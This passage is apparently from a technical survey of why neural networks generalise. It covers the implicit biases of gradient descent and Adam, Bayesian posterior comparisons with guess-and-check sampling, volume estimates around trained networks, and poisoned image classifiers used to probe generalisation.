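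If the two weights have independent standard Gaussian priors, conditioning on the example gives a posterior mean of (1, 2), the same answer as ordinary gradient descent. The prior density depends only on the distance from the origin, so along the line of exact fits it peaks at (1, 2) and falls off equally on both sides. If gradient descent starts from random draws from this prior instead of from zero, its end points follow the posterior exactly, as they did for wide networks in which only the last layer was trained.

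The equal-step method is harder to restate in terms of a prior. Among the exact fits, a prior with density proportional to e^(−max(|w₁|, |w₂|)) peaks at (5/3, 5/3), but its posterior mean is about (0.77, 2.11). Finding the peak of a posterior can give a different result from averaging over it or sampling from it.

### The widest margin

In classification, the usual loss never reaches zero at any finite weights. Once a linear classifier labels every example correctly, doubling its weights lowers the loss further, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues, although only their direction affects the predicted labels.

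Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent turns this direction towards the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This is the result used earlier for the threshold unit. The theorem assumes that some linear boundary separates the classes, that the steps are small enough, and that the loss has an exponential tail, as the usual one does. Unlike with squared error, the starting point doesn't matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the maximum margin as playing the same role in classification as the smallest norm in regression.

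The exponential tail of the loss explains the result. An example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score grows, so late in training nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary. Further steps add multiples of these examples to the weights, and eventually these additions are much larger than the initial weights.

Convergence in direction is very slow. After t steps the loss is of order 1/t, but the error in the direction of the weights typically shrinks only as 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the data, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, but the error on held-out images fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. The held-out loss meanwhile rose from 0.77 to 1.18, as one would expect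 if growing weights make the network assign higher probability to its remaining wrong answers.

Much less is known about deep networks. Many theorems cover only homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without biases, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), Lyu and Li showed in 2019 that if the weights of such a network settle into a direction under gradient descent, that direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. The direction need not have the largest margin overall. The margin is also measured relative to the size of the weights, and it is often unclear what that implies about the function.

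### Low rank from small weights

A table of film ratings has a row for each viewer and a column for each film, and most of its entries are missing. The rank of a full table is the number of independent patterns needed to build its rows. One way to fill in the missing entries is to write the table as a product of N matrices, which is a linear network with N layers, and train the matrices to fit the known entries. Even when the architecture doesn't limit the rank, gradient descent from small initial weights tends to find a table of low rank.

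Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, explained why. The singular values of a matrix are the strengths of its separate patterns. For very small steps and suitably balanced initial weights, a singular value σ grows at the rate

N × σ^(2−2/N) × pull,

where the pull measures how quickly strengthening that pattern would lower the loss. Suppose two patterns start at strength 0.001, with constant pulls of 1 and 0.5. When the first reaches strength 1, the second is at about 0.5 if N = 1, 0.03 if N = 2 and 0.006 if N = 3. In a deep factorisation, a few strong patterns can therefore fit the data before the weaker ones have grown much.

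Researchers had conjectured that gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Arora and colleagues tested this on random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. When many entries were known, the smallest-nuclear-norm solution and the trained networks both recovered the matrix. When few entries were known, the networks found solutions with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, and they filled in the missing entries more accurately than the smallest-nuclear-norm solution did.

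*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) gives a case where no norm can explain gradient descent's preference. The matrix to be completed has top row (x, 1) and bottom row (1, 0), and x is missing. Its determinant is x × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1 for every x. But with common random initialisations, the product of the initial matrices has a positive determinant half the time, and with balanced weights and tiny steps the determinant never changes sign. A run that starts positive can therefore approach the three known entries but never match them exactly. As the bottom-right entry approaches 0 and the off-diagonal entries approach 1, the determinant can stay positive only if x grows without limit. Every norm of the matrix then goes to infinity, while the matrix gets ever closer to rank 1.

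This rules out norms but not every prior, since a prior that favours nearly low-rank matrices could also favour a huge x. For the prior that random weights define, however, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess and check gets worse at such problems as the factorisation gets wider.

### Low frequencies first

Networks also tend to learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones. Pakman and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Arpit and colleagues as evidence that networks learn simple or low-frequency patterns before memorising noise.

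In the infinite-width limit, the size of the effect follows from the tangent kernel. Take the earlier ReLU network with one hidden layer and spread the training inputs evenly around a circle. The principal components of Θ(t), which training fits in order of size, are then waves around the circle. Working this out from the formula for Θ(t), a wave with two cycles is learned about 9 times as fast as one with four, and about 74 times as fast as one with ten. (Without biases, this network cannot represent waves with three, five or any higher odd number of cycles.)

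Networks trained by gradient descent learn low frequencies first largely because of their architecture. If a model were a sum of waves with one weight for each, its kernel would contain all the waves equally, and the model would learn them all at the same speed.

### Step size and noise

The results so far mostly assume small steps, but large steps can rule out some exact fits. Consider again the network f(x) = v·w·x, trained to output 1 at x = 1 with half the squared error as the loss. Any weights with v·w = 1 fit exactly, and the greatest curvature of the loss at such a point is v² + w². Gradient descent with step size η can settle there only if this curvature is below 2/η, because otherwise each step overshoots by more than the last. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so training can settle at (1, 1), where the curvature is 2, but not at (5, 0.2), where it is about 25. Both points compute f(x)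 = x, so here the step size affects only the weights. In larger networks, sharp and flat fits may compute different functions.

Full-batch training often runs close to this limit, a regime researchers call the edge of stability. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier experiments in which the curvature rose until training became unstable. The loss spiked, then resumed an uneven decline while the curvature stayed near the limit.

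Steps well below the limit still have some effect. To a good approximation, gradient descent with step size η follows the path that infinitely small steps would take on the loss

L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖².

For SGD, the penalty is η/4 times the average squared length of each batch's gradient, so it discourages weights at which the batches' gradients differ. With squared error, all these gradients are zero at an exact fit. The penalty therefore cannot directly favor one exact fit over another, but it can change which one SGD reaches.

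Geiping and colleagues used this penalty to test whether the noise in SGD is essential. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, first with batches of 128 images and then with the full training set at every step. They added the changes below one after another.

| Training method | Accuracy on held-out pictures (%) |
|---|---|
| SGD | 95.70 |
| Full batch, otherwise the same settings | 75.42 |
| Ten times as many passes and a new step-size schedule | 87.36 |
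| Limit on the length of the gradient | 93.85 |
| Gradient penalty and larger steps | 95.54 |
| Penalty computed on smaller groups of pictures | 95.68 |

These runs still used random crops and reflections of the images. Geiping and colleagues replaced them with ten fixed altered copies of the dataset, so that only the initial weights were random in full-batch training. The full-batch run reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same copies.

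So noise is not necessary for good generalisation, at least on this task. Most of the original gap seems to have been an optimisation problem, because the changes up to and including the gradient limit closed about 18 of the 20 points and brought the training loss roughly to SGD's level. SGD may still have a useful bias, because closing the last two points required a penalty designed to imitate that bias, and adding the same penalty to SGD made little difference.

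### Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent slopes. If the slopes change slowly, all weights move by about the same amount, as in the equal-step method above. Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 2) with label +. Gradient descent turns the weights towards (1, 2), while equal steps turn them towards (1, 1). On the new input (3, −2), the classifier trained by gradient descent outputs −, and the one trained with equal steps outputs +.

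Which margin Adam favours depends partly on ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero and that people often treat as unimportant. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, showed that full-batch Adam with a small ε first comes close to the widest margin relative to the largest weight. As the slopes become small compared with ε, the steps start to resemble those of gradient descent, and the classifier slowly turns towards the Euclidean maximum margin. If the step size shrinks as 1/√t, the updates change after a number of steps proportional to (log 1/ε)², which is about 340 for the common setting ε = 10⁻⁸. The classifier changes after a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, where 1/ε is 100 million for the same setting. Many training runs would presumably stop before the classifier changes.

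Batch size also matters. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam reaches the Euclidean maximum margin when it uses one example per step, even without the effect of ε.

With more layers, Adam may have no fixed preference. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, studied linear networks trained with an idealised version of Adam that has ε = 0 and changes the weights continuously. They asked whether there is a fixed function of the weights, such as a norm, for which training always ends at a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum among weights that classify the data with a given margin. For networks with more than two layers and a constant step size, they proved that no convex function has this property, apart from constants. If each layer has only one unit, no non-constant function has it, convex or not.

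This happens because the loss falls so fast that the running averages still reflect the large slopes from early in training. The relative step sizes of the weights then settle at values that depend on the early path. From that point on, Adam behaves like gradient descent with a different fixed step size for each weight, and it favours a wide margin, with the margin measured in a way that depends on the run. If the steps shrink quickly enough, the averages track the current slopes and the preference no longer depends on the run. Gronich and Vardi found signs of both behaviours in three-layer ReLU networks trained on 1,024 handwritten digits. Their theorems don't cover standard transformers, which are not homogeneous.

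The choice of algorithm can also change how complex the learned function is. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks on data with one cluster of negative examples and two of positive ones. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used only one input, while Adam learned a bent boundary that used both and was closer to the best possible one. The networks had the same architecture, so a difference in function priors cannot explain the result. The paper's proof assumes infinite data, a simplified loss and Adam without its running averages, so it does not cover the choice among functions that fit the training data exactly. But Adam also did better than SGD on several benchmarks where a simple feature, such as a coloured patch, is misleading.

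### One prior for every training set

For any single training set, the distribution over functions that training produces is a prior that reproduces the results of training. A useful prior has to do so for every training set. This requirement is strict because, with noiseless labels, Bayes' rule removes the functions that fail to fit and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged.

The threshold unit violates it. When the unit is trained by gradient descent on the single example f(+,−) = +, the weights (b, w₁, w₂) turn towards (1, 1, −1), which computes "x₁ or not x₂". Adding the examples f(+,+) = + and f(−,+) = − changes the maximum-margin solution, and training ends at "copy x₁" instead, even though "x₁ or not x₂" gets both new examples right. A Bayesian who was certain of one function would not drop it after seeing two more examples that it predicted correctly, so no prior over the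 unit's 14 functions can give both results.

The path does not contribute to this failure, since every starting point leads to the same answer. A Gaussian prior over weights can even describe the maximum-margin solution, which is the point of highest density among weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. But the highest density over weights is not the probability of a function, and requiring a minimum score is stricter than requiring the right label.

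When the outcome depends on the path, even this kind of description may be unavailable. In Gronich and Vardi's proof, different starting weights lead to a continuous range of classifiers for the same two examples. The gradient penalty for large steps isn't a prior either, because computing it requires the training data. A fixed prior could still be a good approximation for ordinary networks and datasets.

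## Does gradient descent find what random sampling would find?

Guess and check, which draws random weights until they fit the training data, samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, and the proof is short. A single draw computes a particular fitting function f with probability P(f), and it fails to fit the data with probability 1 − P(S). The first draw that fits therefore computes f with probability

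P(f) + (1 − P(S)) P(f) + (1 − P(S))² P(f) + … = P(f)/P(S),

which is P(f|S). Buzaglo and colleagues accordingly treat guess and check and posterior sampling as the same procedure.

Comparing SGD with guess and check would show directly how much the training algorithm adds to the prior, but guess and check needs 1/P(S) draws on average. If two-class labels are as hard to fit as coin flips, 32 examples take about four billion draws. For 10,000 handwritten digits, the PAC-Bayes results of Valle Pérez and colleagues imply a P(S) of roughly 2⁻²¹⁰⁰, so guess and check will never be feasible. Researchers have therefore approximated the posterior, used tiny training sets or estimated volumes indirectly, and their answers differ.

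### A million trained networks

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues approximated the posterior. In their main experiment, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to classify digits as odd or even, using 10,000 MNIST images and squared error. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ different functions could fit the training set. They trained the network a million times and counted how often each labelling appeared.

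For the posterior, Mingard and colleagues used the network's infinite-width Gaussian process. With the labels coded as −1 and 1, the regression formula gives a joint Gaussian distribution for the 100 test outputs. They drew a million samples from this distribution, kept only the sign of each output, and again counted the labellings.

The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. A few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of each sample, and the two estimates of a labelling's probability typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two probability estimates were also clearly correlated for convolutional networks, a recurrent network trained on 45,000 film reviews and several variants of SGD.

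Mingard and colleagues conclude that the posterior determines what SGD finds "to first order". They mean that it predicts which functions come up often when probabilities, which range over many orders of magnitude, are compared on a logarithmic scale. The remaining differences, or second-order effects, depend on training settings such as batch size and step size, which don't change the posterior. When they trained the same network with Adam and the usual classification loss, the test error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. Making the steps four times larger reduced the second figure to 2.14%.

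Doubling the error matters a great deal to anyone who wants a good classifier, but the increase is small compared with the 50% error of guessing. The paper's claim is about why networks generalise at all, not how to tune them.

SGD follows gradients and does not sample weights at random, so its agreement with random sampling needs an explanation. Mingard and colleagues argue informally that if the region of weight space that computes one function is 10²⁰ times as large as the region that computes another, then training probably reaches the first function from a much larger set of starting points. Other influences on training would have to be enormous to reverse such a ratio.

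This suggests that the agreement should weaken when the posterior is less lopsided. An experiment tested this by randomising 20% of the training labels and using 50 test images. The labellings that both methods found still covered 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability, but only 24.3% of SGD's. The average error was 5.80% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for SGD. So with noisy labels, SGD mostly found functions that are very improbable under the posterior.

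The agreement on clean labels is also a little less impressive than it looks. A classifier with an error rate below 2% averages fewer than two mistakes on 100 images, so any two accurate methods that tend to misclassify the same images will share their most common labellings. Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different images were roughly independent, so about 100 error rates, one per image, nearly determine the distribution over labellings. The test can still detect differences between methods. The infinite-width NTK ensemble had an average error of 1.69%, between the other two, yet the labellings it produced covered only 65.8% of SGD's probability.

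Another difficulty is that the Gaussian process calculation for squared error conditions on training outputs close to −1 or 1, whereas guess and check only requires the right signs. In the earlier example with three inputs at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the middle output is positive with probability 0.89 if we know only that the two outer outputs are positive, and 0.97 if we know that both equal 1. Mingard and colleagues did condition on signs alone in their experiments with the usual classification loss. The correlation was still strong, but weaker than with squared error, which they attribute to a cruder approximation of the posterior.

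### The volume hypothesis

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran guess and check directly. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The networks had to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, given 2 to 32 training examples. The randomly drawn networks that fitted the training set reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's, even though a network of this size can fit so few examples and still misclassify the test images.

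Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this result. Under this hypothesis, networks generalise mainly because weights that generalise well fill most of the volume of weights that fit the training data. If so, a search without gradients should also find weights that generalise well. They tested this on larger training sets with pattern search, which changes one weight at a time and keeps changes that lower the training loss. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. In slides on the work, they acknowledge that this is not direct evidence for the hypothesis. Pattern search doesn't sample at random, so it could have a helpful bias of its own.

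Later papers use the name for different claims. For Pakman and colleagues, the hypothesis is that weights with low test error take up a large volume among the weights with zero training error. This is a claim about the space of weights and doesn't depend on gradient descent. Scherlis and Belrose use the name for a claim about training, that the relative volumes of different neighbourhoods in weight space are the main factor, apart from the loss, in determining which kinds of networks gradient descent produces. Suppose that weights which generalise badly filled 99% of the volume with zero training error. The claim about weights would then be false, but the claim about training could still be true if SGD usually ended up among those weights. If SGD reliably found the other 1%, both claims would be false.

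Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a basic explanation, and regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. Whether a function generalises depends on the test data as well as the network, so a large volume of good solutions must come from a match between the prior and the task.

Chiang and colleagues compared guess and check with SGD only between networks in the same band of normalised loss. They rescaled each layer to a standard size before computing this loss, because larger weights can lower the loss without changing any label. According to the slides, SGD would do much better if the networks weren't grouped by loss, because most of the networks that guess and check finds have higher losses.

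That concession is substantial because most of the posterior probability is in the high-loss bands. Comparing only networks with the same loss therefore removes one thing SGD might contribute, its tendency to reach low normalised loss.

### Initial weights and margins

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced much of the apparent agreement to the initial weights. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 are large for a network like LeNet, so its outputs are large too. When the network classifies an example correctly with a score of 20, the slope of the usual loss is only about 2 × 10⁻⁹. SGD therefore practically stops as soon as the network classifies the training examples correctly, while the boundary between the classes is still very close to some of them.

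Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets with SGD on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and found another 2,000 by guess and check. With the original initialization, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. When they scaled each layer's initial weights to its number of inputs, as is standard, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess and check's accuracy didn't change, because multiplying a layer of this network by a positive constant doesn't change any predicted label.

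The posterior is therefore the same for both sets of initial weights, but SGD's error fell from 16.4% to 3.7%. So at most one of these two ways of running SGD could be sampling from the posterior, and the one people use clearly isn't.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted all 16 training images, so a method that stopped once it reached a fit would have left them unchanged. SGD lowered the loss further, and test accuracy improved in almost every case. Weights that generalise this well must therefore be rare among those that fit the 16 images.

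Peleg and Hein also object to how Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss. Dividing a network's output by the size of its weights works for a single architecture but can mislead when the widths differ. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input image, measured over the training and test images, which gives a quantity closely related to the margin. At a given loss, guess and check appears to improve with width under the original normalisation but to get worse under the new one.

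Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which avoids this ambiguity. Across LeNet, a plain fully connected network and a small residual network, widening the layers improved accuracy with SGD but made little difference with guess and check. It also had little effect on the probability that a random network fits the training data. Adding layers reduced accuracy with guess and check, and with SGD it either reduced accuracy or left it about the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and they used at most 32 training images, which is too few to support that claim.

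The prior still accounts for most of the improvement over chance in these results, and SGD removes most of the remaining errors. A random LeNet that fits 16 images classifies 82.8% of new ones correctly, while guessing would get about half right.

### Wide and deep factorisations

Experiments on a few images can't show what happens as networks grow without limit. For matrix factorisation, the method of filling in tables described earlier, Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check's accuracy on the unknown part of the table falls to chance as the width grows. In the limit, it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. The proof allows an activation function between the matrices if it is antisymmetric, meaning φ(−z) = −φ(z), as tanh and the identity are.

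A 2-by-2 table is enough to see why. Suppose the table is the product of a 2-by-n matrix and an n-by-2 matrix, both with standard Gaussian entries, divided by √n. Three entries are known to equal 1, and guess and check accepts any product that matches them to within a small tolerance. If n = 1, the rows are multiples of each other, so the missing entry must be very close to 1.

If n is large, the four entries are close to jointly Gaussian, like the outputs of a wide network. They are also uncorrelated, because each pair of terms from two different entries contains a mean-zero factor that is independent of the rest. Uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent, so the three known entries carry almost no information about the fourth. For large but finite n, the posterior mean of the missing entry is about 1/n, with a standard deviation close to 1. At a width of 100, guess and check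 fills in a nearly random number centred on 0.01. Gradient descent from small initial weights is biased towards low rank and fills in a value close to 1.

The same holds when the data are measurements of the table other than single entries. In the limit, every direction that is not measured is independent of the measurements, so conditioning on the data does not change its distribution.

The assumption about the activation function matters. If relu acts on the entries of the second matrix, two entries in the same row of the product have a correlation of 1/π however wide the factorisation is, because relu has a positive mean. Known entries therefore carry information about unknown ones. In image classification, overlap between inputs creates further correlations, and very wide random networks conditioned on MNIST classify it well. The theorem shows that guess and check can do worse than gradient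 descent, but this need not hold for wide networks in general.

Depth has the opposite effect in this setting. Alexander and colleagues proved that, with no activation function and a Gaussian prior that keeps the product at a fixed size, guess and check becomes perfect as the number of matrices grows. When many random matrices are multiplied, the strongest pattern in the product outgrows the others exponentially, so the rescaled product is very nearly rank 1. If the true table also has rank 1, enough measurements determine the rest of it.

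Adding layers to Peleg and Hein's image networks made guess and check perform worse. Depth concentrates the prior on certain functions, which helps only if the target is one of them.

### Larger training sets

Guess and check should improve with more data. Suppose that good functions, with a 2% error rate, have a millionth of the prior probability of bad functions, with a 30% error rate. Each training example multiplies the ratio of good to bad by 0.98/0.70, or 1.4, on average. After 32 examples the good functions have only about 5% of the posterior. After 60 they outweigh the bad ones by nearly 600 to 1. The guarantee that Buzaglo and colleagues proved relies on the same effect.

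So the results with 32 images or fewer may be weak evidence about ordinary training sets. To study larger sets, researchers have borrowed a method from statistical physics that estimates volumes without drawing random networks until one fits the data.

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. They define entropy as the logarithm of this volume. Their tasks included separating points on a spiral, predicting house prices and classifying images. At low training loss, the test performance with the largest volume was generally at least as good as what SGD reached. This supports the volume hypothesis and seems to contradict Peleg and Hein. In the journal version (2026), they add that the advantage over SGD is larger in narrower networks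 and, in one example, disappears once the network is wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues thought the amount of data might explain the conflict, so they tested intermediate dataset sizes. They used networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1. The smallest has 75,958 weights, so there are 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible networks. They wanted to estimate g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

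Their method, the Wang-Landau algorithm, is a random walk through the space of networks. Each step proposes flipping a few weights, typically between three and nine. If the flip would change the network's accuracies from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′), the walk accepts it with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1. With the correct g, the walk would spend equal time at every combination of accuracies, because the lower probability of accepting moves to common combinations would exactly offset the larger number of networks that have them.

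g is unknown at the start, so the algorithm sets it to 1 everywhere and, at every step, multiplies its value for the current combination by a fixed factor. This pushes the walk away from combinations it has visited often. When the visits are roughly even, the algorithm replaces the factor with its square root and continues. Once the factor is very close to 1, the values of g are proportional to the true counts. Several walks run in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy and occasionally swap networks. The longest run took 645 hours.

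The table gives the smallest network's test accuracy in per cent. The column for random fits shows the accuracy at which the number of perfectly fitting networks peaks. The counts fall so quickly on either side that guess and check would almost always find a network with close to this accuracy. The other columns show the accuracy after training on the full set at every step and after training on small batches.

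| Dataset | Training examples | Typical random fit | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Pakman and colleagues also tested a deeper and a wider network on both datasets. Full-batch gradient descent led in all six cases, by 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 examples, 8 to 17 with 300 and 5 to 14 with 600. They conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the training set grows.

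SGD's lead generally shrinks as the number of training examples grows, but between 300 and 600 examples it grew slightly in three of the six cases. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink whenever both methods approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, a typical random fit made 1.7 times as many mistakes as SGD with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST, so any estimate of when the two methods would agree would be a guess.

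The relevant quantity may be the ratio of weights to examples rather than the number of examples. Pakman and colleagues place the experiments of Yang and colleagues in the large-sample regime, but one of these used 250 MNIST images, fewer than the 600 in the largest runs of Pakman and colleagues. Its network had only 362 weights, or about 1.4 per image. The smallest network of Pakman and colleagues had 127 weights per image even with 600 images, and Peleg and Hein's full-size LeNet had more than 300. In that case, a larger dataset would not close the gap for a network that grows along with it. The finding that the high-entropy advantage is stronger in narrow networks also suggests that the ratio matters. However, the wider network of Pakman and colleagues had slightly more accurate random fits than the base network in five of six comparisons, so width doesn't always harm guess and check.

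Volumes around trained networks change with data in a similar way. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found that weights that generalise well exist even for small training sets, but in regions so small that training is unlikely to find them. With more data, these regions become large relative to those around other minima.

### What "almost" can mean

"Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost" answers its own question in its title. On a loose reading, the answer means that the posterior separates the few functions that training may find from the vast number that it never will. There is good evidence for this, because even in the experiments least favourable to the volume hypothesis, networks that fit the training data at random do far better than chance. With 600 MNIST images, the smallest network of Pakman and colleagues reaches 75.0% accuracy when fitted at random,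 compared with 10% for guessing, and gradient descent adds another 13.5 points. With 30 images, random fitting improves on guessing by 18.5 points and gradient descent adds another 30.2. The prior therefore supplies most of the improvement with 600 images but well under half with 30.

Read strictly, the claim that SGD finds what random sampling would find means that SGD returns each function with its posterior probability. This is false in the infinite-width limit, in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and, when the labels are noisy, in Mingard and colleagues' own experiments.

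Counting arguments need a ratio of prior probabilities large enough that training is unlikely to overturn it. For the common labellings, Mingard and colleagues typically found that the probabilities under training and under the posterior agreed to within a factor of ten. An error of this size doesn't matter if the posterior makes one outcome 10²⁰ times as probable as another. But if the posterior makes them equally probable, the chance that training produces the first rather than the second could be anywhere from 9% to 91%. This evidence therefore gives very little support to an argument that one kind of network is only a few times more common than another.

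The factor of ten also comes from a test set of only 100 images. The probability of any exact labelling falls roughly exponentially as the test set grows, and discrepancies between two distributions can multiply in the same way. If two distributions differed by a factor of 2 on each block of 100 images, they would differ by a factor of about 1,000 over ten blocks. Two methods could therefore have nearly the same error rate and still assign vastly different probabilities to a complete function.

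All these studies used networks that are small by current standards, and most used datasets that a classifier can fit exactly. The comparison is hard to define for a language model. In its training text, the same opening words can continue in many ways, so no setting of the weights predicts every next word, and guess and check in its original form would never stop. The procedure would have to accept networks whose loss is below some threshold, and the posterior would depend on that threshold.

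## Measuring the volume around a trained network

Finding a language model by sampling random weights is infeasible, so researchers start from a trained network and estimate how much of the weight space around it behaves in nearly the same way. This local volume, measured under the initialisation distribution, is the probability that random weights land in that neighbourhood. The function's total probability may be higher, since weights elsewhere may compute it too.

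### Searching along random directions

Scherlis and Belrose define the neighbourhood by the network's outputs. They move away from the trained weights in a random direction until the outputs on held-out inputs differ from the original ones by an average KL divergence of 0.01. They find this distance, r, by binary search. In n dimensions, the plain volume of the neighbourhood is the average of rⁿ over all directions, multiplied by the volume of a ball of radius 1. To get a probability instead, they integrate the Gaussian density along each line.

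With few directions, the estimate is almost certain to be far too small. Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with radius 1 along half of its axes and radius 10 along the other half. It has the same volume as a ball whose radius is the geometric mean of these radii, about 3.16. But a line in a random direction has a component along every axis, so it soon leaves through one of the narrow sides. If r is the distance from the centre to the boundary along this line, 1/r² is close to the average of 1/R² over the axis radii R, which makes r about 1.41. Raising the ratio of the two radii, 3.16 and 1.41, to the 1,000th power shows that the estimate is too small by a factor of about 10³⁵².

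The estimator is still unbiased because a few extremely rare directions are long enough to make up the difference, but no feasible sample includes them. Large overestimates are very unlikely, since an unbiased estimate of a positive quantity is at least 10ᵐ times too large with probability at most 10⁻ᵐ, so in practice the result is a lower bound.

Scherlis and Belrose improve the naive estimate by sampling the long directions more often and dividing by a factor that corrects for the oversampling. In the example, this is equivalent to reshaping the ellipsoid into a ball of the same volume, so that any single direction gives the right answer. Nobody knows the axes of a real network's neighbourhood, but it is probably long in directions where Adam's running averages of squared slopes are small. Because large overestimates are so unlikely, the correction that gives the largest volume is the most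 accurate. In a small network, Adam's averages worked well. The full matrix of curvatures should work better in theory, but it hardly improved on the naive estimate.

### One chance in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸)

For the trained Pythia 31M, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. Reordering hidden units gives other copies of the network elsewhere in parameter space, but counting them barely changes the figure. A layer of 1,000 units has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ orderings, which would remove fewer than 2,600 of the zeros.

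The negative logarithm of the probability is the number of bits needed to specify the network, to within the tolerance, with a code based on the initialisation distribution. For Pythia this is about 1.2 billion bits, while storing its 31 million weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers takes only about 1 billion. So either the estimated volume is still too small, or the initialisation distribution is a poor code for trained weights, perhaps because many of them lie far in its tails. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth.

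Comparisons between networks are probably more reliable than the absolute figures. During Pythia's training, the local volume fell rapidly at first and then smoothly, as one would expect if the network was taking in more information.

### Poisoned networks

Huang and colleagues trained a network that fitted every training picture of house numbers but scored 28.2% on the test. It is called "poisoned" because its loss included a term that rewarded wrong answers. They also looked for poisoned networks close to the path of ordinary training, using a simple task with two classes of points arranged in a spiral. They saved the weights every ten passes through the data and started poisoned training from each saved point. Each time, they found nearby weights that fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on the test, where guessing scores 50%. The ordinary run ended at 98.5%.

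Huang and colleagues proposed that SGD avoids the bad networks because they take up so little volume. On the house numbers, the region with loss below 0.1 was at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger around good networks than around bad ones. A small difference in width can produce a gap this large. In a network with 269,722 weights, the size of one they trained on CIFAR-10, a region 9% wider in every direction has a volume about 10,000 orders of magnitude larger.

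Scherlis and Belrose found the same ordering in an image network with 3.4 million weights. The poisoned network had the larger local volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, as the poisoned network began to overfit. At the end of training, its volume was smaller even when measured on clean training pictures, which both networks classified equally well.

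These comparisons are between single neighbourhoods, and there are far more bad functions than good ones. CIFAR-10's test pictures have about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ bad labellings, so even if each were 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times less probable than a good one, together they would be roughly as probable as that good one. If good functions dominate the posterior, we would expect poisoned neighbourhoods to be small, but their small size doesn't establish that good functions dominate.

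A large volume is not a reliable sign of a better network either. Fan and colleagues confirmed that poisoned networks have smaller volumes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but when volume was measured on a small training set, networks trained on more data also had smaller volumes, even though they performed better. On the spiral task and in modular arithmetic, ordinary training in some cases reached a smaller neighbourhood than those of networks trained on more data. This counts against a simple preference for the largest neighbourhood, unless small neighbourhoods are so numerous that together they fill more space, as Fan and colleagues suggest.

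### Rescaled weights

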